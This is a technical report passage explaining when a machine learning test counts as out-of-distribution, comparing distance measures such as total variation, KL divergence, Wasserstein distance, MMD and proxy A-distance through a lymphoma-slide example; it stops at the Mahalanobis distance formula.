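# When a test counts as out-of-distribution: measuring the distance between training and test data

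## What does it mean to call a test out-of-distribution?

Researchers train a machine learning model on one set of data, the training data, and score it on another, the test data. An in-distribution test uses held-out data from the same probability distribution as the training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses data said to come from a different distribution, and researchers usually take a good score on it as evidence that the model has learned something that holds beyond the training examples. Researchers use the label in work on photographs, text, medical scans and robots, but it has no agreed definition. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) reported little consensus on a formal one. In *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022) observed that authors often leave the definition implicit and that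 it varies with the application.

### What an ordinary held-out score promises

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from follicular hyperplasia, a benign overgrowth, on microscope slides of lymph nodes. A hospital has thousands of slides with confirmed diagnoses, and a researcher divides them at random into a training set and a test set. The rule for dividing them is the split. In theory, the slides come from a distribution, which gives every possible pair of slide and diagnosis a probability of turning up at that hospital. The support of the distribution is the set of slides with non-zero probability, roughly anything the hospital's laboratory could produce. Because the split is random, both sets are samples from the same distribution. If the slides are also independent of one another, the data satisfy the IID (independent and identically distributed) assumption.

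We can then use the score on the test part to estimate the classifier's accuracy on new slides from the same distribution, even if we don't know how the classifier works. Suppose it gets 95% of 1,000 held-out slides right. The standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), about 0.7 percentage points, so its accuracy on new slides very probably lies between 93.6% and 96.4%.

Learning theory can also estimate how many training examples suffice. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, start from a classic theorem of this kind. Let d be the VC-dimension of a class of candidate rules, meaning the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of labels. Then a constant times (d/ε) log(1/δε) examples are enough: with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule in the class that fits them all errs on at most a fraction ε of new draws.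 (Deep networks typically have far too high a VC-dimension for the bound to explain their success, as the same paper concedes.)

Both results concern averages over a single distribution. They allow bad predictions on rare slides, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and neither covers slides from any other distribution. Even a very small change can put data outside their scope. Aaronson and colleagues imagine a training set of cat and dog photographs in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red, and then a new photograph in which it is yellow. One rule is to name the animal. Another is to name the animal when the pixel is red and the opposite animal when it is yellow. Both rules fit the training data equally well, and a network can represent them about equally easily, but they disagree on every photograph with a yellow pixel. No one seriously expects a practical system to fail here,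 but the reason has to lie in which rules the learning algorithm favours by default, not in the theorem.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses a model's expected loss under the deployment distribution Q as its expected loss under the training distribution P plus a term for the change from P to Q. A random split estimates the loss under P but gives no information about the added term.

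Höltgen and Williamson (2024) argue in *Which distribution were you sampled from?* that true data-generating distributions do not exist, that the idea of them can obscure choices researchers have made, and that finite populations would be a better starting point. For the lymph nodes, this would mean naming the population, such as one hospital's slides from certain years, which is good practice whether or not one accepts the rest of their argument.

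### Moving the classifier to another hospital

*Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* reports what happened when researchers tried such a move. They took all their training and validation slides from their own centre and then tested on slides from other centres, which follow different staining protocols. On the home slides every model reached an AUC of 1.0. On the external slides the AUC fell to between 0.63 and 0.69. (The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 amounts to guessing.)

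Distribution shift is any difference between the training and test distributions, and a change of hospital can cause several kinds. If only the stain changes, the slides look different, but a pathologist would still give each piece of tissue the same diagnosis. This is covariate shift, in which the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the relation between input and correct output, p(y | x), stays the same.

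In label shift, the mix of diagnoses, p(y), changes, but slides of a given disease look the same as before. A cancer referral centre, for example, would see a larger share of lymphomas. If half of the first hospital's cases are lymphoma and 80% of the second's are, a slide equally typical of both conditions should be given a 50% probability of lymphoma at the first hospital and 80% at the second. A classifier that still uses the first hospital's proportions will underestimate the probability of lymphoma at the second.

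Concept shift changes the correct answer for the same input. For example, the second hospital may have adopted stricter criteria for malignancy, so the same slide now gets a different diagnosis. Usage varies, and *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) also counts new classes as concept shift, as when a classifier trained only on cats and dogs is given a fox.

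Real moves tend to mix these, and you can't tell from a fall in AUC how much is due to the stain and how much to the patients. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about systems that learn by acting in an environment. An OOD evaluation may differ from training in the starting state, the observations, how the environment responds, the rewards, or several of these, and the OOD label doesn't specify which.

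### Generalisation and detection

The term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) is used for two research problems. OOD generalisation concerns whether a model still predicts well on shifted data. OOD detection concerns whether a system can flag an unfamiliar input so that, for instance, a person can take over. In *Expecting The Unexpected*, Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues (2023) give a case where only detection makes sense. A classifier has to label a picture as a dog or a cat, but the picture contains one of each, so there is no correct label for it to predict.

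A detector needs a threshold. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) sets out the usual formulation, in which the detector computes a statistic from a single input and declares the input OOD if the statistic falls below a chosen value k. The lymphoma researchers used a statistic for which higher values indicate OOD inputs, the variance of a model's predictions when parts of the network drop out at random. With a threshold of 0.03, they discarded no more than 10% of predictions on home slides and over half of those on external slides.

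Detecting that a slide is unfamiliar is different from predicting that the model will get it wrong. Guerin (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argues that good detection results can give a false impression of safety, and that a monitor should be judged by whether it discards incorrect predictions. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, add that there is no reason to expect a classifier trained only on its own classes to be good at recognising anything outside them. This report treats the distance between training and test data as a question about generalisation, and discusses detection only where it supplies thresholds.

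### "The distributions differ"

Under the standard definition, a test is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the joint distribution of inputs and outputs in testing, P_te(X, Y), differs from the one in training, P_tr(X, Y). Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024) use this definition in *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, as do Tamang and colleagues in their survey. *Explanation Shift* (2023) compares only the inputs. A hospital with identical slides but new diagnostic criteria would therefore be out-of-distribution under the surveys' definition and in-distribution under the one in *Explanation Shift*.

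None of these definitions sets a minimum distance between the training and test distributions. Suppose the average brightness of slides follows a normal distribution at both hospitals, with the same spread, but the second hospital's mean is a thousandth of a standard deviation higher. The distributions differ, so the test is OOD, even though someone guessing from brightness which of the two equally likely hospitals a slide came from would be right about 50.02% of the time at best. If the mean were a thousand standard deviations higher, the test would be OOD in the same sense. Under a strict reading, almost any test on newly collected data is OOD. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that the same-distribution assumption rarely holds in practice, and lists patient demographics and hospital protocols among the reasons.

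Results on tests labeled OOD therefore vary widely. The lymphoma models performed close to chance on their OOD slides. *A public generalizable AI tool for automated segmentation of coronal brain tissue* also reports an OOD test, on 218 photographs from a separate dataset. The median Dice score, which measures the overlap between a predicted outline and the correct one on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.981, compared with 0.985 in-distribution. Either the second shift was much smaller or the second model was much more robust, and we can't tell which from the label.

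A large distance doesn't guarantee a hard test either. In the red-pixel example, the training and test photographs have no image in common, so the total variation distance, a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1, is 1. Yet the change is trivial for any sensible classifier. But Yu and colleagues note that no model can generalise to test data that bear no resemblance to the training data, and they insist that researchers restrict the type and degree of shift they consider. Researchers often do so without giving a number. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (2024), for example, distinguishes near OOD data, whose distance from the original distribution is "positive but relatively small", from far OOD data, which are distinct and probably unrelated.

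### Four kinds of OOD data

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticize this definition, which they call difference-in-distribution. They worry that because the term "out-of-distribution" is ambiguous, people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when the progress holds only in limited cases. They propose replacing the single category with four: transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions.

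A transformed distribution results from applying an operation to familiar data. Guille-Escuret and colleagues, for example, blur photographs or add noise or artificial snow. *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization* (2024) formalises this as a transformation T that changes the inputs but not the labels, and considers the error on the transformed data. Recolouring the first hospital's own slides to imitate another stain would be a shift of this kind.

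The second hospital's actual slides form a related distribution. No known operation turns the old slides into the new ones, but both collections come from the same sort of process. As another example, Yu and colleagues mention recommender systems that learn from users in the United States and then serve users in other countries.

A complement distribution covers what the training distribution leaves out. For the lymphoma classifier, that means lymph nodes with a third kind of lesion, which the researchers called "unfamiliar data" and treated separately from the external slides. Some authors reserve the term OOD for new classes like these, as *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes, while others include changes of style or context.

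Synthetic distributions consist of artificial data. Guille-Escuret and colleagues used image generators to make 25 pictures for each of the thousand classes in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs.

Detection results suggest that the worry about over-reading is justified. Guille-Escuret and colleagues tested a range of detectors on several sorts of shift. One of them, ViM, used with a vision transformer, separated new classes from ordinary ImageNet pictures with an AUC of 0.96. Its AUC was only 0.61 on generated pictures and 0.57 on adversarial ones, which carry small perturbations designed to fool a classifier. A paper that reported only the first figure would make ViM look better at OOD detection than it is. Farquhar and Gal therefore also offer a template for stating the scope of the shift that researchers considered.

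### Inside and outside the covered region

Interpolation is prediction inside the region that the training data cover, and extrapolation is prediction outside it. This distinction differs from the one between in- and out-of-distribution tests. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes sampling that covers the whole domain in distorted proportions from sampling that covers only part of it. Both produce a distribution shift, but in the first case every test input still lies within the support of the training distribution, so there is no extrapolation in this sense.

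The answer then depends on how one draws the region. Suppose the training slides come from tissue sections either 2 or 5 micrometres thick, and a test slide comes from a section of 3.5. The model interpolates if the region is the whole range from 2 to 5, but extrapolates if the region includes only the neighbourhoods of the observed values. Drawing the region gets harder as the number of inputs grows. *Synbols* (2020), which uses artificial images of characters, includes splits that leave large holes in the combinations of properties such as size and rotation, while keeping the distribution of each property by itself comparable.

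Sometimes the region covered by the training data is easy to define. *Predictive modeling of significance thresholding in activation likelihood estimation meta-analysis* uses models trained on simulated datasets, so the researchers knew exactly which values the simulations covered. Each dataset had between 10 and 150 experiments, and no experiment had more than 300 subjects. Most people who work with photographs or text don't have known limits like these, so they have to construct a boundary.

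Any such threshold needs a representation, a distance and a cut-off. The representation is the list of numbers that describes each input, which might be raw pixel values, a few hand-made measurements of colour and texture, or the internal features of a network. The choice of representation can determine whether a test counts as OOD, since a test may be OOD in its raw data but not in the features a model has learned. In the cats and dogs example, if only the top-left pixel differs between training and test, removing it from the representation reduces the distance from its maximum to zero. Aaronson and colleagues prove a related result. With enough training examples, a rule that depends on few features carries over to any test distribution that matches the training distribution on the features used by the learned rule and the true rule, however much the other features differ.

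The distance turns two sets of such descriptions into one number, and the cut-off determines which numbers count as OOD. Researchers can make these choices without stating a definition. *p-DkNN* (2022), which describes a detection method, calls the precise definition of OOD elusive and acknowledges that the method's distance metric, neighbour graph and statistical tests implicitly define what it treats as OOD.

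*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text together, illustrates these choices. To check whether two sets of photographs share a distribution, it represents them with features from DINOv2, a vision network that learns without labels. It measures the distance between them with maximum mean discrepancy, which compares the averages of the two sets after a mathematical mapping. It then applies an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than some tolerance. The tolerance is the cut-off, and researchers have to choose it before they run the test.

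## How is the distance between two distributions measured?

Suppose again that the average brightness of slides follows a normal distribution at both hospitals. We can choose the scale so that the training data have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). The second hospital's slides have the same spread but a mean of d, so the test data follow N(d,1). Any sensible distance should grow with d, and all the common ones do. They differ in how fast they grow, whether they have a maximum, and how they rank other kinds of shift.

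### Total variation and Kullback-Leibler divergence

Let p(x) be the density of the training distribution P, and q(x) that of the test distribution Q. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)| = ½ ∫ |p(x) − q(x)| dx

Total variation is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. With d = 1, the event that best separates the hospitals is a brightness above 0.5, halfway between the two means. About 31% of training slides and 69% of test slides are that bright, so the total variation is the difference, 0.38. For any d, total variation equals 2Φ(d/2) − 1, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

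The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence uses the ratio of the densities:

KL(Q‖P) = ∫ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)) dx

The ratio q(x)/p(x) is how many times more likely a given brightness is at the second hospital than at the first. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio over the second hospital's slides. Here the logarithm is dx − d²/2. Since x averages d at the second hospital, the divergence is d²/2, which quadruples when the shift doubles.

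KL is not a metric, because it depends on the order of the two distributions. Suppose the second hospital's slides have the same mean brightness as the first's but a tenth of the spread. Then KL(Q‖P) is 1.8, while KL(P‖Q) is 47.2. The values differ because every slide from the second hospital would look ordinary at the first, but most slides from the first would be very improbable at the second. Anyone who reports a KL divergence therefore has to state its direction.

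### Wasserstein distance

Neither total variation nor KL depends on how far apart two brightness values are. The Wasserstein distance does. If we think of P as a pile of sand, the distance is the least work needed to reshape it into Q, where moving a grain costs more the farther it travels:

W_r(P, Q) = (min over plans γ of the average of ‖x − y‖^r)^(1/r)

A plan γ pairs each starting point x with a destination y, so that the starting points follow P and the destinations follow Q. The Wasserstein distance with r = 1 is also called the earth mover's distance, and with r = 2 it is called Wasserstein-2. In the brightness example, the optimal plan moves every point by d, so both distances equal d.

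KL divergence and Wasserstein distance can rank the same two shifts in opposite orders, so which test set is "more OOD" depends on the measure. *A View on Out-of-Distribution Identification from a Statistical Testing Theory Perspective* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2024) gives an example with distributions over the values 0, 1 and 2. One shift has a KL divergence of 0.645 and a Wasserstein distance of 0.442. The other has a lower KL divergence, 0.196, but a higher Wasserstein distance, 0.572, because it moves probability farther.

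### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that scores how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−(x − y)²/2σ²), which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) gives the formula as

MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

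where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E denotes an average. In words, it is the average similarity within each dataset minus the average similarity between them.

The kernel determines which differences between distributions the MMD detects. With k(x, y) = xy, the squared MMD is the squared difference of the means, so two hospitals whose data have equal means but very different spreads would be at distance zero. Kernels that give a distance of zero only when the distributions are identical, such as the Gaussian, are called characteristic.

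Even with a Gaussian kernel, the researcher has to choose the bandwidth σ. For a shift of d = 2, the MMD is 0.75 when σ = 1 and 0.20 when σ = 10. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) mentions a common rule that sets σ to the median distance between all pairs of sample points. If the training and test points are pooled for this, a more distant test set gets a larger σ, so MMD values for two test sets are not on the same scale unless the researcher fixes σ in advance.

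### Proxy A-distance

We can also measure the distance by how easily a classifier tells the two datasets apart. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, describe the procedure, which they take from earlier work by Ben-David and colleagues. Label every training input 0 and every test input 1, mix them, and divide the mixture at random into two halves. Train a classifier on one half to predict the label, and measure its error e on the other. Then

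proxy A-distance = 2(1 − 2e)

If the classifier does no better than chance, e is 0.5 and the distance is 0. If it makes no mistakes, the distance is 2. The classifier predicts the hospital, not the disease, so the procedure needs no diagnoses from the second hospital.

The measured distance depends on the type of classifier. Ganin and colleagues trained linear support vector machines with a range of settings and used the lowest error. On a single input such as brightness, a linear classifier can only pick one cut-off and assign everything above it to one hospital. For the hospital with the same mean and a tenth of the spread, the best cut-off gives a distance of 0.80, while a classifier that can pick out a middle interval gives 1.60.

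With the best possible classifier, the proxy A-distance is twice the total variation. This follows from a theorem in *OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) that caps the classifier's accuracy at ½ ∫ max(p(x), q(x)) dx, or (1 + TV)/2. An actual classifier is usually less accurate than that, so a low proxy A-distance can mean either that the datasets are similar or that the classifier is weak.

Here are the values for the brightness example, with a bandwidth of 1 for MMD.

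| Shift d | Total variation | KL | Wasserstein-2 | MMD | Lowest possible error e | Ideal proxy A-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.22 | 40% | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.42 | 31% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 2 | 2 | 0.75 | 16% | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 4.5 | 3 | 0.95 | 7% | 1.73 |

No row marks a natural boundary between an ordinary test and an OOD one. As d grows, every distance rises smoothly and the lowest possible error falls smoothly. The distances also differ in where they change fastest. Total variation rises most steeply near d = 0 and then levels off, whereas KL keeps accelerating. A threshold at half the maximum total variation would correspond to a shift of about 1.35, but the same rule can't be applied to KL or Wasserstein because they have no maximum.

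Test data can differ from the training data and still have a high density under a model fitted to the training data, so checking for low density can miss the difference. Zhang and Wischik (2022) explain why in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*. If the training data follow N(0,1) and the test data cluster tightly around 0, the test data have a higher average density than the training data. Similarly, a model fitted to CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 pictures. Zhang and Wischik recommend comparing p(x) with q(x), as KL and the proxy A-distance do, instead of using p(x) alone.

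### Saturation and units

Suppose the training data are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. One test set is spread evenly from 2 to 3, and another from 100 to 101. Neither overlaps the training data, so for both test sets the total variation is 1, the ideal proxy A-distance is 2 and the KL divergence is infinite. The Wasserstein distance is 2 for the nearer test set and 100 for the farther one. The first three measures are based on overlap, so they saturate, or stop growing, once there is none.

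Saturation can occur at tiny distances too. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, compare points spread evenly along a vertical line with the same line moved sideways by θ. For any θ other than zero, the total variation is 1 and the KL divergence is infinite, while the Wasserstein distance is |θ|. They argue that this case is common in practice, because data such as images tend to occupy thin surfaces within the space of possible inputs, and two such surfaces rarely share more than a negligible part. Total variation between two sets of raw photographs is therefore likely to be close to its maximum whether the shift is large or as small as a change of camera.

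A divergence can also saturate in practice when the distributions overlap. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) plots the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL with a finite maximum, for two normal distributions as they move apart. The curve flattens as the overlap disappears, while the Wasserstein distance continues to match the shift.

The Wasserstein distance has the disadvantage of depending on the data's units. If a researcher converts lengths from metres to millimetres, the distance goes up by a factor of 1,000, although the data are otherwise the same. KL doesn't change, because the conversion scales p(x) and q(x) by the same factor and their ratio stays the same. Total variation and the ideal proxy A-distance don't change either. MMD changes if the bandwidth stays fixed, but not if the researcher sets the bandwidth by the median rule.

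One remedy is to divide the gap between the means by the standard deviation of the training data, as the brightness example does. But then the distance also depends on how varied the training data are. If the first hospital collected more varied slides, doubling the standard deviation, the same gap between the means would give half the distance.

### Why estimates get worse in many dimensions

The table uses exact formulas, but researchers have only samples. This is a minor problem in one dimension but a serious one in many dimensions, because the samples become sparse.

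Total variation and KL need densities, and the simplest way to estimate a density is to divide the space into cells and count the slides in each. If each input is divided into ten intervals, 10,000 slides give an average of 1,000 per cell for one input and 100 per cell for two. For ten inputs there are ten billion cells, nearly all of them empty. Two sets of slides from the same hospital would hardly ever have slides in the same cell, so the estimated total variation between them would be close to 1.

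Suppose two hospitals' data are both drawn uniformly from a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, and we estimate the Wasserstein distance between them using 10,000 points from each. The true distance is zero, but a typical point's nearest neighbour in the other sample is roughly 0.4 away, and any transport plan has to move the point at least that far. The estimate therefore can't be much below 0.4, even though the two distributions are identical.

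With MMD, noise in many inputs can hide a real shift. Suppose brightness shifts by one standard deviation and all other inputs are pure noise with the same spread. The shift adds 1 to the average squared distance between a training slide and a test slide. Without the shift, that squared distance would average 2 with brightness alone and 2,000 with 1,000 inputs, where it would vary by about 90 from pair to pair. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) concerns this loss of power in high dimensions.

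A classifier faces the same difficulty, since it has to find the one useful input among 1,000. If its error is measured on held-out data, two datasets from the same distribution will look distant only by chance. But if the sample is too small for the classifier to learn a real difference, the estimated distance will be too low.

### Raw inputs, descriptors or learned features

Because of this, researchers rarely measure distances between raw images or texts. They first replace each input with a shorter representation, and the choice of representation can affect the measured distance as much as the choice of formula.

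Comparing raw inputs avoids deciding in advance what to leave out. But pixel-by-pixel distances often have little to do with content. If we move a photograph of fine stripes sideways by one stripe's width, nearly every pixel changes, though a person would hardly notice.

Hand-made descriptors, such as a slide's average colour or the density of its cell nuclei, are short and easy to interpret. But a distance computed from them misses any difference they leave out, as with the red pixel.

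Learned features come from a trained network. For text, *Rethinking GA2Ms* describes a benchmark called BOSS, which uses sentence embeddings to measure how far apart datasets are. These embeddings are lists of numbers that place sentences of similar meaning close together, so two reviews that praise a film in different words can count as close.

Applying the same fixed function to both datasets can lower the total variation but never raise it, because any event we can describe with the features is also an event in the raw data. The ideal proxy A-distance therefore can't rise either, but measured values often do. Ganin and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that the proxy A-distance between Amazon reviews of different products was higher on features from an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its input, than on the raw word counts. The measured distance rose because the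 new features made the reviews easier for a linear classifier to separate, not because the reviews themselves had moved apart.

*Semi-supervised representation learning via dual autoencoders for domain adaptation* (2019) calculated the distance between the two distributions before and after learning new features. The distance rose on a spam dataset, fell on Reuters news stories, and rose on some tasks and fell on others in two other collections. The method gave satisfactory results on all four, so the direction of the change did not show whether the method worked.

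Researchers often take the features from the network they want to test, which makes the distance specific to that network. Training tends to preserve information that helps with the network's task and discard the rest, so two networks trained for different tasks can put the same pair of datasets at different distances. Training may even have made the shift harder to detect in the features. Ganin and colleagues trained a network so that a classifier could not use the network's features to tell two sets of reviews apart. The proxy A-distance fell as intended, although the reviews had not changed. The scale of the features is also arbitrary. Multiplying a network's last layer of features by ten and dividing the weights that follow by ten leaves every prediction unchanged but makes the Wasserstein distance ten times as large.

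*Explore and Exploit the Diverse Knowledge in Model Zoo for Domain Generalization* (2023) includes the network φ in its notation for the distance, to show that the distance depends on the network. Such a distance may well help predict that network's errors, but it is a poor basis for calling a dataset OOD in general, or for comparing two models on "the same" shift. For that, researchers need one representation that doesn't come from any of the models they are comparing.

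### The convex-hull argument

Some researchers check whether each test point lies within the region that the training points cover, instead of measuring a distance between distributions. They usually define that region as the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains every training point. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points. A point lies in the hull if it is a weighted average of training points, with nonnegative weights that add up to 1.

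Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) use this definition in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*. They begin with a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a k-dimensional ball. As k grows, the probability that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier points tends to 1 if N is above 2^(k/2)/k, and to 0 if N is below it. For k = 100, this threshold is about 11 trillion points.

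A high-dimensional ball has nearly all its volume close to its surface. In 100 dimensions, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius. A new point therefore almost certainly lands near the surface, where an enormous number of earlier points would be needed to surround it. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) concludes that generalisation requires extrapolation even when training and test data come from the same distribution.

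The relevant dimension is that of the smallest flat subspace containing the data. If all the data lie in a flat four-dimensional slice of a much larger space, the extra dimensions make no difference. But if the data lie on a curved surface, all the dimensions it curves through count. When Balestriero and colleagues simulated data along a one-dimensional curve that winds through many dimensions, the number of points needed still grew exponentially with the number of those dimensions.

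Real images behave similarly. *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets* (2021) reports that every CIFAR-10 test image lies outside the convex hull of the training images, although the CIFAR-10 test set is a standard in-distribution test.

Because networks work with features rather than pixels, Balestriero and colleagues checked whether interpolation occurs in feature space, using a network that produces 512 features. With 10 features chosen at random, 90% of ImageNet test pictures fell inside the hull. The share dropped to 26% with 20 features and 1% with 30.

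In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) objects that the number of features exaggerates the real dimension. He used an autoencoder to compress the last 128 features of small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10. Eight numbers, and sometimes four, were enough to preserve the networks' accuracy. In that compressed space, nearly all test points lay inside the hull.

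But compression can also create interpolation where there was none. Balestriero and colleagues took the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and applied eight popular methods for drawing such data in two dimensions. In the drawings, many corners fell inside the hull of the others. Bonnasse-Gahot's compressed features still support the same classifications, which partly answers this objection. That shows the compressed space keeps what the classifier needs, but not that it is the only correct space in which to draw the hull.

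Other writers reject the move to a space where more test points fall inside the hull. *Extrapolation Frameworks in Cognitive Psychology Suitable for Study of Image Classification Models* (2021) argues that a model extrapolates whenever a test point is outside the hull, even in high dimensions. In *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026) also say that most high-dimensional test points are outside the hull, and give this as a reason to develop methods that predict beyond the training data.

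Whether a test point counts as out-of-distribution also depends on the shape of the region. *Location Attention for Extrapolation to Longer Sequences* (2019) uses a box that runs from the smallest to the largest training value of each input. Suppose there are 50,000 training points and 3,072 independent inputs, the same numbers as in CIFAR-10. A new point from the same distribution would fall outside the box about 12% of the time, but it would almost certainly fall outside the convex hull.

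Both sides agree that hull membership predicts performance poorly. Balestriero and colleagues infer this from the success of models that, by their definition, always extrapolate. Bonnasse-Gahot tested it with 16-dimensional compressed features, where about half of the test points were inside the hull. A test point's distance to the nearest training point predicted whether the network would classify it correctly, and hull membership added little reliable information. *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning* (2020) had suggested that this is because a point just outside the hull may have close neighbours in the training data, while a point inside it may be far from any training point.

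The convex hull is more useful when we measure how far outside it the test data lie. The CIFAR-10 test images lie outside by about 27% of the hull's diameter, which at least allows comparison with other test sets. *Improved uncertainty quantification for neural networks with Bayesian last layer* (2023) likewise starts from a yes-or-no definition, based on the hull of a network's features, and then introduces a continuous cost. But a graded measure again needs a threshold to decide which tests count as OOD. As a yes-or-no definition, the convex hull fails for high-dimensional data because it classifies ordinary held-out test sets as OOD.

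### Two kinds of shift that one number can't separate

A single distance also doesn't show what has changed. Ye and colleagues, who built OoD-Bench (a different benchmark from the 2026 OODBench), split distribution shift into two parts. Diversity shift comes from features that appear in only one of the two datasets, such as a drawing style absent from the training pictures. Correlation shift comes from features that appear in both datasets but go with different labels in each.

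Their standard example of correlation shift is Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits coloured red or green. In the training data, colour predicts the digit's class well. The test data has the same colours, but the link between colour and class is reversed, so a model that relies on colour does worse than chance.

Let z stand for the features that don't determine the correct label, such as colour. Then

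D_div = ½ ∫ |p(z) − q(z)| dz, over values of z that only one dataset contains

D_cor = ½ ∫ √(p(z)q(z)) Σ_y |p(y|z) − q(y|z)| dz, over values of z that both contain

Diversity shift and correlation shift both run from 0 to 1. Suppose each dataset is half red digits and half green. In training, 10% of red digits and 90% of green ones belong to class A, and in testing the two percentages swap. No colour is new, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each class changes by 0.8, so the correlation shift is 0.8. The definitions assume that the mix of labels and the rule for assigning them stay the same, so they don't cover label shift or concept shift.

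Ye and colleagues compared their measures with older ones on Colored MNIST. When they reversed the correlation between colour and digit, the earth mover's distance was 0.08, compared with 0.06 when there was no shift, and MMD was 0.01. Their estimate of correlation shift was 0.67. The older measures probably missed the change because the total amounts of red and green were the same and only their pairing with digits differed. When they instead added blue, a colour absent from the training data, MMD rose to 1.00 and their estimate of diversity shift rose to 0.93. Another single-number index they tried did respond to the change in correlation, but it can't be used to tell which kind of shift has occurred.

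Most benchmarks contained mainly one kind of shift. PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, had an estimated diversity shift of 0.81 and no correlation shift. CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits arranged so that hair colour correlates with gender in training but not in testing, had an estimated diversity shift of 0.02 and correlation shift of 0.29. ImageNet-V2, a newer set of pictures that is very hard to tell from ImageNet by eye, had an estimated diversity shift of 0.01 and correlation shift of 0.49.

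The distinction matters when researchers choose a training method. Invariant risk minimisation, which is meant to stop a model from relying on unstable correlations, reached 60.2% on Colored MNIST, compared with 29.9% for ordinary training. On PACS it scored 81.1% and ordinary training 81.5%. None of the methods that Ye and colleagues tested beat ordinary training consistently on both kinds of shift. (Invariant risk minimisation did not clearly beat it on the more realistic correlation-shift datasets either.)

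Neither number measures difficulty. Ordinary training scored 63.3% on Office-Home, well below its score on PACS, even though Office-Home's diversity shift was only 0.17. Office-Home has 65 classes and PACS has 7, which must explain part of the gap.

The estimates also depend on the network used to find the relevant features. Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two datasets apart, then estimate densities in its eight-dimensional feature space. They found no significant difference between networks on Colored MNIST, but on the same split of PACS, four networks gave diversity shifts of 0.81, 1.30, 2.68 and 0.66, though the true value can't exceed 1.

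The method also uses a cut-off, because an estimated density is almost never exactly zero. Ye and colleagues treat a feature value as missing from a dataset if its density there is below 10⁻¹², a figure they chose empirically. In the brightness example, both densities are positive everywhere, so the diversity shift is 0 for any d under the strict definition. With the cut-off, it is practically 0 at d = 3 but over 0.99 at d = 10.

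## How is distance measured when several input parameters shift at once?

Test data often differ from training data in several ways at once. In iWildCam, a wildlife photo dataset, the training and test pictures come from different automatic cameras, and the number of pictures per species also varies. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses iWildCam as an example of concurrent shifts and notes that earlier benchmark studies mostly examined one kind of shift at a time. To measure distance when shifts are concurrent, researchers have to combine changes in many inputs into one number or decide which change to report.

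### Why it isn't enough to check each input's range

A simple check compares each test value with the smallest and largest training values of the same input. Suppose a researcher describes each lymph-node slide by its average cell size and average nucleus size, and standardises both to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. Large cells tend to have large nuclei, so let the correlation be 0.9. One test slide has the values (1.5, 1.5), meaning large cells with large nuclei, and another has (1.5, −1.5), meaning large cells with small nuclei. If the values follow a normal distribution, about 13% of training slides are at least 1.5 standard deviations from the mean on each input, so both test slides easily pass the range check. But the training data contain many slides like the first and almost none like the second.

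The Mahalanobis distance takes the correlation into account:

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

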